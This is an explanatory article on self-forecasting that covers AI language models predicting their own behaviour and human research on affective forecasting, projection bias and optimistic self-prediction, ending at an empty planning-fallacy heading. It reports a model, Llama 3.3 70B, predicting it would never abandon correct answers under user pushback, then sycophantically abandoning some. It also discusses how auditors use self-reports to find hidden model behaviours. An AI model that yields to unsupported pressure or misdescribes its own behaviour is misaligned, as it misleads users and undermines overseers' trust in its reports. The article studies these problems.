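# How well AI systems forecast their own future behaviour and states

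## What a forecast of one's own behaviour is

A self-forecast is a prediction of one's own later behaviour, performance or state that can be checked against what happens. People make one when they say how long a job will take them or how they will feel after moving house, and psychologists have found regular errors in such forecasts. Researchers and developers now also ask for self-forecasts from AI systems, mostly the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

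In mid-2026, for example, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, to predict how it would behave if it answered a multiple-choice exam question correctly and the user then insisted that another option was right. They asked separately about 34 academic and professional subjects, and each time the model predicted that it would switch to the user's answer in 0 out of 100 such situations. The researchers also staged the exchange with 20 questions in each subject, and Llama did give up correct answers, more often in some subjects than in others.

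*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines unsupported yielding as giving the right answer when nobody objects, then abandoning it when the user pushes back without any new information. In rational updating, by contrast, the model starts out wrong and corrects itself once the user supplies relevant evidence, which is what a developer would want. The rate of unsupported yielding therefore covers only the questions that the model first got right. If a model gets 15 of 20 questions right and abandons 3 of those answers after such pushback, its rate is 3/15, or 20%. A forecast of 0% would be 20 percentage points too low.

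### Forecasts, reports, explanations and promises

Any self-forecast needs a question about something the model will do, a prediction in reply, and a later outcome to compare with the prediction. The exchange with Llama has all three. The question has to be specific enough for the outcome to show whether the prediction was right. "Are you easily swayed?" is too vague, because nobody could say how many times the model would have to be swayed for a "no" to be wrong.

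Models also make statements about themselves that resemble forecasts. "I am confident in this answer", for example, describes the model's present state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the word "introspection" for a model's access to its own internal states, and prefers "self-modelling" or "self-simulation" for claims of the form "given this situation, I would respond like that". Other researchers use "introspection" for both, so two papers with the word in their titles may be about quite different abilities. A claim about how the model would respond in a situation becomes a self-forecast once someone puts the model in that situation.

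When a system explains a past act ("I switched because the user seemed sure"), the act is already on record and only its cause is in doubt. Counting later switches cannot establish that cause by itself.

Promises are harder to separate from forecasts, because the words can be identical. "I won't switch" may be an estimate, or it may commit the speaker to a rule. A person who breaks a promise has behaved badly, not just predicted wrongly. Llama's 0 could be a guess at a frequency or a statement of how an assistant ought to behave, and anyone who scores it against a count is treating it as a guess.

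### How a language model gets to an answer

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The *prompt* is the text that someone gives the model. The *context* is everything the model can read at a given moment, including the prompt, the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the model has just written.

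*Sampling* means picking the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. A setting named *temperature* controls how much they differ. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1, and can choose no other token. It answers "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, it always picks the top-scoring token. So at ordinary settings, "will you switch?" often has no single true answer even for one fixed question, and the forecast should be a frequency.

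A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that then stay the same across conversations. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes from the weights and the current context to produce the next token. Researchers usually use "internal state" to mean a pattern in the activations. A *functional state* is an internal condition that researchers identify by its effects on the model's behaviour, without claiming that the model feels it.

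Probes and steering are two common tools for working with activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses activations to predict, for example, whether the model is about to give a wrong answer. Researchers train it on examples they have already labelled. In *steering*, researchers add a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs and observe how its behaviour changes.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and researchers use it to give a model a new behaviour to study.

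Many models can also write a *chain of thought*, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. This text becomes part of the context and affects everything after it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an *agent* as a system that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt what it does next. Such an agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls tools such as a web browser and tracks the task's progress.

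The same weights may act differently at another temperature, without a chain of thought, or inside another harness, so a model's "own behaviour" can mean the behaviour of different systems. If someone asks a chatbot what it would do as an agent with access to a company's email, they are asking about a larger system that has the chatbot as one component.

### Where a forecast can come from

A person who wants to say how often they give in to a stubborn colleague can think back over past arguments. A language model on its own cannot. In the account that van Duijn and colleagues give, it is a memory-less function, which takes a prompt $p$ and returns an answer $a$:

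$$f(p) \rightarrow a.$$

The weights do not change between calls, so the model retains nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier turns with each new message. Longer-lasting memory usually works in a similar way, with the software saving notes and later adding them to the context. Without such notes, Llama had no record of any earlier user disagreeing with it.

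So a forecast has to come from somewhere else, possibly the text that the model trained on. That text includes a great deal about AI assistants, from news stories about flattering chatbots to research papers on earlier models. A model can use it to form a general idea of how assistants behave and apply that idea to itself. There is much less text about this particular model, since most of the training data predates it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that people have long experience of their own conduct and many chances to learn from it, whereas a model's behaviour in hypothetical situations is poorly documented and so largely missing from its training data. Later stages of training often use the model's own outputs, but they shape its habits without giving it a record of its behaviour that it can look up.

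The prompt can supply information that the training text lacks. A researcher might include the exact exam question, or a list showing how often the model switched in other subjects. This may well improve the forecast, but it gives the model no advantage over a person or another model reading the same prompt.

The remaining possibility is that the model works out the answer by its own computation. In self-simulation, a model predicts the second word of its reply by internally computing the reply, or the beginning of it, and reading off the second word. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that nobody can recover the simulated response from the prompt alone, so such a forecast rests on something that a reader of the prompt does not have. Self-simulation best fits forecasts of one reply to one prompt. No single run shows how often Llama gives in across hundreds of different arguments. To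 forecast that rate, the model would have to simulate many cases and tally them, or carry a usable summary of its habits in its weights.

*Privileged access* is information that a system has about itself and that an outside observer with the same behavioural record lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a physiological measurement. The paper also considers a model that names its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. The model could have inferred the temperature from the sentence's style, as an outsider could, without access to the setting itself. A correct self-report is therefore weak evidence of privileged access until someone has checked how well an outsider does with the same clues.

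Because a model has no memory between conversations, a forecast made in one cannot influence its behaviour in another. Researchers can therefore measure the behaviour first and ask for the prediction afterwards, provided the result never reaches the model. If both happen in the same conversation, the forecast is in the context and the model may act to match it. Likewise, a promise made in one conversation does not affect the next unless someone includes it in the prompt.

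### Five things a model can forecast

Questions about a model's future differ a good deal in what it would take to answer them, and in what counts as the outcome.

| Target | Example of a question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | What will the second word of your reply to this prompt be? | The reply |
| A tendency across situations | In how many of 100 such disputes would you switch to the user's answer? | A count over many trials |
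| Success and duration on a task | Will you fix this software bug, and how long will it take you? | A test of the repaired program, and a clock |
| An internal state | What state will you be in after an hour of insults? | A probe, or behaviour that the state affects |
| Behaviour after further training | How will your answers change if developers fine-tune you on these examples? | The same questions, put to the retrained model |

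Success on a task depends on the world as well as on the model. A model could predict every line of code it will write and still be wrong about whether the code works. Similarly, to forecast its exam score, a model needs to predict its answers and judge whether they are correct.

When a system forecasts its own internal state, the outcome is uncertain because researchers cannot observe a state directly, as they can a reply. They have to infer it from a probe or from indirect signs in behaviour, so if the forecast does not match the measurement, either could be wrong.

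A model's forecast of its behaviour after further training is a self-forecast only in a loose sense, because the model making the prediction and the model it is about have different weights. The term still makes sense, since the developer wants to know what this model will become, but anything the model could learn by simulating its own answers would be about its current weights.

### Why developers ask

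Asking a model to forecast its behaviour takes less work than measuring that behaviour. Llama's forecast for a subject took one short question, while the measurement took 20 staged arguments. The difference is much larger for agents. The same researchers also tested models as airline booking agents, with eight runs for each task, up to 40 steps in a run, and a second model playing the customer. Other behaviour is impractical or dangerous to bring about. A bank cannot stage a financial crisis to see what its trading agent does, and a developer may want to know what a training run will do to a model before paying for it.

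A forecast can also help an auditor decide what to measure. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studies questions that ask a model to predict its own behaviour, and picks out the claim in the reply that would most shape an auditor's concrete hypothesis. The auditor can then test that hypothesis. The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate for this, because a false lead only wastes some testing.

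A forecast has to meet a much higher standard if it is to replace a test. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, a safety assessment has to cover a wide variety of situations, possibly including far-off hypothetical ones, so there will always be cases that nobody has measured. But checking whether a model can predict itself means comparing its predictions with its actual behaviour, which is what the assessor wanted to learn. Researchers mostly get around this by testing self-forecasts where the behaviour is easy to measure. They need separate evidence to show whether accuracy in those cases carries over to ones where measurement is difficult or dangerous.

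## How focalism and immune neglect lead people to misjudge their future feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an *affective forecast*. People rely on such forecasts when they decide whether to marry, change jobs or have an operation. In the late 1990s Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues compared people's forecasts with the feelings they later reported. People mostly expected an event to change their happiness more than it did. The researchers proposed two explanations, focalism and immune neglect. Other psychologists later argued that the wording of the questions caused part of the error.

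### Forecasters and experiencers

The basic design compares *forecasters*, who predict how they will feel after an event, with *experiencers*, who report how they feel after it happens. Both answer on the same scale, for example from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy), and the error is the forecast minus the report.

The quickest way to run such a study is to compare two groups. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked 194 students who had never been through a romantic breakup how happy they would be two months after one. Their average forecast was 3.89 out of 7. But 36 students who had been through a breakup in the past two months rated their current happiness at 5.42 on average, about the same as the forecasters' current rating of 5.27.

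But the two groups may have differed from the start. Students who would take a breakup very badly may cling to their partners or avoid relationships, which would put them among the forecasters. Some of the experiencers had presumably ended the relationship themselves and were glad it was over.

Following the same people before and after the event removes this problem. In 1994 the same researchers stopped 57 people outside a Texas polling station just after they had voted for governor. Supporters of Ann Richards rated their happiness at 5.00 and predicted it would be 4.07 a month after a defeat. Richards lost to George Bush, and a month later her supporters reported 5.33. But this design can lose participants (the researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters the second time), and people who have made a forecast may remember it and adjust their later report.

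A forecast can be wrong about a feeling's direction, intensity or duration. People rarely get the direction wrong. As Gilbert and colleagues put it, most people know that they would enjoy a weekend in Paris more than gallbladder surgery. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) calls overestimating a feeling's intensity "intensity bias" and overestimating its duration "durability bias". It lists projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones, as a separate error. *Impact bias* means overestimating either the intensity or the duration of one's feelings about a future event.

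Errors in predicting intensity and duration are hard to separate in practice. If Richards's supporters were happier after a month than they had expected, they may have overestimated how unhappy they would be at first or underestimated how quickly they would recover, and a single later measurement cannot show which.

### Focalism

Focalism means forecasting feelings about an event while neglecting everything else that will be going on. A football fan who imagines the Monday after a defeat thinks about the defeat, but the actual Monday also has lectures, lunch and an essay to finish. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) reasoned that if this neglect makes people overestimate their future feelings, they should overestimate less when they think about the rest of their lives before forecasting.

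They tried this on football fans at the University of Virginia and its rival Virginia Tech. In the first study, 88 fans made forecasts one to two months before the two teams met in 1995. About half of them first did a listing exercise, which the researchers presented as part of a different project. These students estimated how many hours they would spend on each of ten activities, such as going to class, studying and seeing friends, on a specified day shortly after the game. They then filled in 24 blanks, one for each hour of the day. All 88 fans predicted their general happiness after a win and after a loss, and how much they would think about the game.

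Fans who had done the exercise expected the result to matter less over the following three days and expected to think about it less. The exercise made no clear difference to their predictions for the day of the game.

To test whether the more moderate forecasts were also more accurate, in 1997 the researchers asked 263 fans at the two universities to rate their happiness on Mondays or Tuesdays over five weeks. On a nine-point scale, Virginia students averaged 0.04 points below their earlier happiness after a win and 0.13 above it after a loss. Virginia Tech students averaged 0.15 below after a win and 0.01 below after a loss. Some students also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and Saturday's game came up in 3 of 283 entries.

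A third study followed the same 27 people throughout. Two months before a 1996 game that Virginia went on to win, fans who had not done the exercise predicted that a win would leave them 1.43 points above their current happiness. The day after the win, they reported being 0.14 points below that earlier level. Fans who had done the exercise predicted a rise of 0.08 and reported a fall of 0.54. The exercise thus cut the average error from 1.57 points to 0.62, but with so few people, the direct test of that reduction was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10). A test tailored to the exact pattern the researchers had predicted was significant.

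Wilson and colleagues thought the exercise worked because it reminded people how much else would be on their minds. But the listed activities also bring feelings of their own, so a fan might have expected the boredom of studying to cancel the joy of a win. To separate these explanations, the researchers asked 73 students to imagine a space shuttle accident that killed everyone on board. One version of the exercise mixed pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, while another listed only neutral ones, such as cooking. If the exercise worked by cancelling feelings, the neutral list should have moderated the forecasts less. Both lists moderated them about equally, which favours the distraction explanation.

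Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted. A final study with 62 students therefore asked about a typical weekday instead of a date close to the imagined event. This time the event was a happy one, an American victory over Iraq. Students who did the exercise predicted that their happiness would rise by 1.08 points, while the others predicted a rise of 2.16. None of those who did the exercise guessed its purpose.

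The researchers also tested statistically whether the exercise lowers forecasts because people expect to think less about the event. If so, its effect should shrink once the analysis adjusts for how much they expect to think about it. Across the four studies with forecasts it did, although only the first study showed this clearly by itself. The analysis cannot establish which prediction changed first, because people may have lowered their happiness forecast and then adjusted their prediction of how much they would think about the event to match. Since the shuttle accident and the victory were imaginary, those two studies show what changes a forecast but not whether the forecast became more accurate. Wilson and colleagues doubted that the exercise would do as much for someone imagining a lottery win or paralysis.

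### Immune neglect

After a rejection, people find reasons why it was unfair, or decide they never much wanted the thing anyway. Gilbert and colleagues call such habits the "psychological immune system". Immune neglect is people's failure to foresee how this system will change their feelings.

The error depends on the process working largely unnoticed. Someone who knew that they would decide within a week that the job was dull anyway would predict about a week of disappointment, and their forecast would show no bias. The process might also have to go unnoticed to work, because an excuse comforts people only while they believe it, and they stop believing it once they catch themselves making it up. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a divorced person who is sure that they never really loved their former spouse, until a friend brings up the 47 love sonnets. People do notice this kind of thing in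 their friends. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that foreseeing it in oneself could be harmful, because someone who knows how easily they will shrug off a failure may not try very hard to avoid it.

Their best-known study concerns the decision to grant an American academic tenure, a permanent post. They wrote to assistant professors at the University of Texas who had not yet faced the decision (the forecasters) and to people who had faced it in the previous ten years. Replies came from 33 forecasters, 47 people who had received tenure and 20 who had not.

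| Average happiness (1 to 7) | Tenure granted: forecast | Tenure granted: report | Tenure denied: forecast | Tenure denied: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

Forecasters expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about two and a half points in happiness over the first five years. Among people who had gone through it, the difference was about half a point and not statistically significant. Only seven respondents had been denied tenure in the past five years, far too few to rule out a real effect, so the study does not prove that being denied tenure doesn't hurt, though people often cite it as proof. It better supports the narrower claim that forecasters expected to be unhappier than those seven people were. Even in that comparison the groups may not match, since the people who would have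 minded most may have worked hardest to get tenure.

The tenure study doesn't isolate immune neglect either. Focalism could produce the same pattern, and the forecasters also overestimated how happy getting tenure would make them, which immune neglect can't explain because it concerns a process that only repairs bad feelings. Pooling the breakup, tenure and election studies, Gilbert and colleagues found a much larger overestimate for bad events than for good ones. This is consistent with immune neglect, but it could also be because losing a partner or a post is a bigger event than gaining one.

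For a more direct test, the researchers staged bad events in the laboratory and varied how easily people could explain them away. If forecasters neglect this explaining away, the variation should affect the feelings people report but not their forecasts.

In one experiment, 91 women read answers into a microphone to apply for a $25 job testing products. Some believed that a single business student would decide, based on questions with little relevance to the job. Others believed that they would be rejected only if three students independently agreed, and they also read an explanation of why each question mattered. Everyone then received a rejection letter. The table gives the change in happiness since arrival, on a ten-point scale, for the women who made forecasts.

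| When | Who decided | Forecast | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reading the letter | One student | −2.10 | −0.40 |
| On reading the letter | Panel of three | −2.11 | −0.68 |
| Ten minutes later | One student | −1.90 | 0.00 |
| Ten minutes later | Panel of three | −2.00 | −1.26 |

The women's forecasts were nearly identical whether a single student or a panel made the decision. After ten minutes, the women rejected by a single student were back to normal, but those rejected by the panel were not. Focalism explains this poorly, because the women spent the ten minutes waiting, with little to distract them from the letter. Another group that made no forecasts gave similar reports, so forecasting had not noticeably distorted the reports.

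The table shows that the women's forecasts of how they would feel just after reading the letter were already more than a point too gloomy. This is awkward for the theory because, by the researchers' own account, the psychological immune system had not yet had time to work. Either something else made the forecasts too gloomy, or people come up with excuses faster than the researchers assumed. The overall test for a difference between the two conditions was also not significant (p = 0.18), so the finding rests on comparisons the researchers had planned in advance.

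The other two experiments had similar results and also had weaknesses. In one, 73 students either imagined or received the news that they belonged to the dullest of three personality types. Students with a high opinion of themselves felt better when the news came from a computer program (5.31 out of 7) than when it came from two clinicians (3.80). Students who only imagined the news did not predict this difference, but two of the four groups in that comparison had only five people each.

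In the other, 143 women predicted or reported their reaction to a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated in a collapsed playpen. Forecasters expected to be about equally upset whether or not careless adults were to blame, but women who read the story were less upset when they were. However, that version also described the baby as severely brain damaged, with only two or three years to live, so blame may not have caused the difference. Forecasters still failed to predict the difference, even though their summary included the same detail.

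### The dispute over question wording

In most of these studies, forecasters imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time later. Experiencers report how happy they are in general, without any mention of the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that this invites a misunderstanding. Someone who has just been told to imagine losing an election may take "how happy will you feel?" to mean "how happy will you feel about the election?" If so, they predict their feelings about the election but later report their general happiness. This differs from focalism, in which people understand the question but mispredict their feelings.

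Wilson and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2000 and offered some evidence against it. They had found the bias in an election study that reminded voters of the result before asking how they felt, and in the job experiment, which measured feelings minutes after the rejection. They also asked 15 students how *often* they would be in a good mood after a 1998 football win. That question is hard to misread, and the students still predicted more good moods than they later reported.

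Levine and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly, with 394 students who had a preferred candidate in the 2008 American presidential election. Before the vote, students made similar predictions whether they were asked how happy they would be in general or about Barack Obama winning. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 and 7.50 out of 9, and John McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. After the vote, the wording made a large difference. Students who reported their happiness in general showed the usual bias, with both camps less affected than they had predicted. When students reported their happiness about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had expected.

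In a follow-up, the researchers asked students how they had understood the general question. Depending on how the options were phrased, 75% or 81% said they had thought it was about their feelings towards the result.

They then tried to prevent the misreading. Students predicted how they would feel after an exam grade lower than they expected. Some first answered two extra questions about how happy they would be with the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students who later got a disappointing grade, those who were not asked the extra questions had predicted a general happiness of 4.42 and reported 6.36. Those who were asked had predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, so their gap was about two thirds smaller, at 0.63 points instead of 1.94.

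Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. They measured how much people overestimated their feelings with Hedges's *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations; 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) objected that this analysis left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies badly, combined conditions meant to produce opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Their recalculations considerably raised the two estimates for feelings about the event.

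| What experiencers reported | Levine and colleagues' estimate | Wilson and Gilbert's recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| General happiness, after a delay | 0.80 | |
| General happiness, immediately | 0.16 | |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Feelings about the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |

The two lower rows rest on seven studies each, so a few coding decisions can change their results substantially. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) defended their coding and added that the overestimate remained larger for general happiness after a delay even with their critics' changes.

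Part of the dispute was over what counts as a delay. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call a two-minute wait a delay, because people are obviously still thinking about what has just happened. Levine and colleagues responded with a new experiment using a story about a child's death. Forecasters predicted that reading it would leave them at 4.92 on a nine-point scale of feeling bad. Readers reported 4.33 immediately afterwards, 3.41 after two filler questions about how well written and absorbing the story was, and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video. So a short interruption can create most of an apparent bias. The immediate gap of 0.59 points was not significant, though it was in the usual direction of overestimation. The experiment does not show whether people would have foreseen such a quick recovery if the researchers had asked.

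Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism might cause the misreading, because people who expect an event to fill their minds will take a question about their general happiness to be about that event. If so, the extra questions in the exam study worked by drawing attention away from the grade. Levine and colleagues replied that both questions were about the grade, and that students who answered them expected to think about it just as much as the others did, which counts against the suggestion, at least for the exam study.

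Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness some time later. The exam study suggests that the standard wording can greatly exaggerate this error. The two sides still disagree about whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel while the event is on their minds. A grant summary on Grantome describes later preliminary results from Heather Lench and Linda Levine, two of the critics, in which people overestimated how often and how long they would have a feeling but predicted its intensity far better.

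The wording dispute is less of a problem for the case for immune neglect. If participants misread the question, all the forecasts in the job experiment could have been too gloomy. But that would not explain why the forecasts did not depend on who made the decision, while the feelings participants reported after ten minutes did. The weakness of this evidence is its small samples.

Even where the average forecast is right, individual forecasts may not be. Students in the exam study who got a disappointing grade predicted their feelings closely on average (they forecast 4.34 and reported 4.04). Yet across all the students who answered that question, the correlation between forecast and report was only 0.31, partly because "lower than expected" covered everything from a near miss to a fail. Levine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling that found an average correlation of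 0.28 across 16 studies. In the Obama study, the correlation for feelings about the result was 0.89, but that figure combines two groups with opposite reactions, so a student could make a mostly accurate forecast just by knowing which candidate they wanted to win.

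## Projection bias and errors in predicting one's own conduct

People who shop for food when they are hungry tend to buy too much, even though they have been hungry many times before. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, attribute this to projection bias, a general error in which people underestimate how much their tastes will change, though they can usually tell in which direction. Projection bias concerns what people will want or enjoy, but people also mispredict what they will do, and they tend to expect better behaviour of themselves than they go on to show.

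### The model

Let $u(c,s)$ be how much a person enjoys consuming $c$ in state $s$. A state can be anything that shifts someone's tastes, such as hunger, a mood or an addiction. Suppose the person is now in state $s$ and wants to predict how much they will enjoy $c$ later, in state $s'$. A perfect forecast would equal $u(c,s')$. In the model, the forecast lies somewhere between the person's future tastes and their present ones:

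$$\tilde{u}(c,s' \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s') + \alpha\,u(c,s), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, the forecast is correct. If $\alpha$ is 1, the person expects to want exactly what they want now.

Suppose a snack is worth 8 to you when you are hungry and 2 when you are full, and your $\alpha$ is 0.5. If you are hungry now and ordering for a time when you will be full, you predict that the snack will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, which is 3 too high. If you were full now and ordering for a time when you will be hungry, you would also predict 5, which is 3 too low. The direction of the error depends on the state people are in when they make the forecast, so projection bias doesn't make them generally too hopeful or too gloomy.

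Projection bias can lead people to buy too much. Someone with a single chance to buy a coat is as likely to wrongly pass it up on a warm day as to wrongly buy it on a cold one. But someone who walks by the shop every day can turn the coat down many times and still buy it on the coldest day of the month, and returning it is more trouble than buying it. The bias also leads people to make plans they later abandon. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a stressed student who takes up smoking and intends to quit after graduating, underestimating how strong the craving will be by then.

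The formula simplifies by using the same $\alpha$ for every kind of state, although someone who is not thirsty can probably imagine thirst better than someone who has never been addicted to cocaine can imagine craving it. It also assumes that people get the direction of the change right. Noise is the one possible exception that Loewenstein and colleagues know of. People seem to expect to get used to it, but it tends to irritate them more over time.

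### Snacks, mugs and winter clothes

The clearest test of the model used free snacks. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a snack to be delivered a week later. They made the offer either just after lunch, when most people are full, or late in the afternoon, when most are hungry, and said at which of these two times they would return. The employees chose between fruit and junk food (chocolate bars, crisps or nuts). When the researchers returned a week later, they let everyone choose again. The results cover 200 people, 50 in each of the four groups.

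| When choosing in advance | When eating | Chose junk food a week ahead | Chose junk food on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

People did take their future hunger into account, since those who expected to be hungry chose junk food more often. But their present hunger also affected the choice, when it should have made no difference. Among people who would be full when they ate, 44% of those who were hungry when they chose asked for junk food, compared with 26% of those who were full. (One of the paper's calculations implies 42% instead of 44%, which hardly matters.)

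All four groups also chose more junk food on the day than they had in advance, including the two groups that were equally hungry both times. Read and van Leeuwen don't count this shift as projection bias. People who are as hungry when they choose as they will be when they eat can judge what they will want from their current appetite. They may have known they would want chocolate and ordered an apple anyway, hoping to make themselves eat better. An advance choice is therefore an imperfect forecast, because it mixes what people expect to want with what they think they ought to have. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing advance choices only with other advance choices.

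Experiments with coffee mugs give a rough estimate of $\alpha$. People usually want more money for a mug they own than they would pay for the same mug. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, owners asked for $6.37 on average and non-owners offered $1.85. Owners guessed that non-owners would pay $3.93, and non-owners guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. These prices give an $\alpha$ of 0.46 for owners and 0.44 for non-owners, so each group's guess was a little closer to the true price than to its own. However, these people were predicting what someone else would do. A related study asked people to imagine that they had been given a mug and to name their selling price, then gave them one. They had set the price too low, as the model predicts, because they did not yet own the mug.

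*Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) looked for the bias outside the laboratory, using records of cold-weather items ordered from a catalogue. If people ordering on a freezing day overestimate how much they will later want a warm coat, they should return more of those orders. The researchers estimated that an order was 3.95% more likely to be returned if the temperature on the order date was 30°F (about 17°C) lower. The effect is small, and a cold snap might also attract less committed customers, who would return more anyway. But returns are better evidence than purchases alone, because a return suggests that the buyer changed their mind. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, which covers more than forty million vehicle sales, found that purchases of convertibles, four-wheel drives and black cars depend heavily on the weather at the time.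 That fits projection bias, though sunny weather may also just make people think of convertibles.

### Expecting to behave better than one does

Most people think they are kinder than their peers, which cannot be true of most people. They might be too generous about themselves or too cynical about everyone else. To find out which, Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, compared people's predictions about themselves and about their peers with what people actually did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives figures from this and later work.

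| Act | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up spilled puzzle pieces, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| The same, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

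In every row, people were far too optimistic about themselves and closer to the truth about others. But they were also too optimistic about others, by more than 20 points in the puzzle study, so the difference is one of degree.

The puzzle study also shows that people overlook how the presence of others affects their own behaviour. A person is less likely to help when there are others around who could do it. Participants expected this effect in other people but thought that they themselves would help just as often either way. An earlier experiment, reported by ScienceBlog (2001), found almost the opposite: students expected the situation to affect their choice, and it didn't. They could take on an unpleasant task or leave it to someone else. Many predicted that they would take it on, especially if the other person was a ten-year-old girl. Most of those who really had to choose took the easier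 task, and they were just as likely to do so when the girl would be left with the unpleasant one. In both studies, people predicted that they would act as a decent person would.

Outsiders are also about as good at predicting which individuals will act as those individuals are themselves. People's predictions about themselves could be informative here even if they are too optimistic, since a student who says "I will vote" might still be much more likely to vote than one who says "I probably won't". In one voting study, people's predictions about themselves correlated 0.51 with what they did, while predictions by strangers who had just five pieces of information about each person correlated 0.48. Dunning also cites research in which room-mates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last better than the student did. He thinks people know more than outsiders about their own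 private doubts and anxieties, but this seems to help them little in predicting their public behaviour.

Epley and Dunning found that part of the difference comes from *base rates*, meaning how often something happens in a whole group. People used base rates to predict what others would do, but were unwilling to use them for themselves. This is understandable because someone who expects to buy a daffodil can believe that most people won't and still think they are an exception. Some of them are right, so the error is visible only across the whole group, where 83% expected to buy a daffodil and 43% did.

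The bias may be partly cultural. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, found that people from individualist cultures, which stress independence, overestimated their own generosity, while people from collectivist cultures, which stress obligations to the group, were generally more accurate. Dunning describes one comparison in which children at a summer school in Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give away. A week later, children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted.

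### Imagined courage and real fear

People can also mispredict their own conduct because they mispredict what they will feel at the time. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. They told the women to write how they would react, not how they should.

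The researchers then staged the interview. Fifty women interviewed for what they believed was a real research assistant job. Half of them got these three questions among ordinary ones, and the other half got equally surprising but non-sexual questions, such as whether people found the applicant morbid.

| Reaction to the harassing questions | Imagined | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer at least one question | 68% | 0% |
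| Left the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Reported the interviewer | 6% | 0% |
| Felt angry | 27% | 16% |
| Felt afraid | 2% | 40% |

About 36% of the interviewees politely asked the man the reason for his questions, but most of them waited until the end, when he invited questions. The more afraid a woman was, the less likely she was to challenge him (a correlation of −0.40), while her anger made no visible difference. Among the women who only imagined the interview, anger was associated with predicting a confrontation. They may have mispredicted their behaviour because they imagined feeling anger rather than fear, as projection bias would suggest for someone calmly filling in a questionnaire.

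The comparison is imperfect because one group of women imagined the interview and another experienced it, and those who came for the job were a few years older on average and presumably wanted it more. The fear figures also come from different measures, since the interviewees rated a list of emotions and the others wrote down what they expected to feel. But the difference in measures cannot explain the gap in refusals, which was 68% versus none. Nerves about being interviewed don't fully explain the interviewees' fear either, because the women who were asked the other surprising questions were less afraid.

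### The planning fallacy

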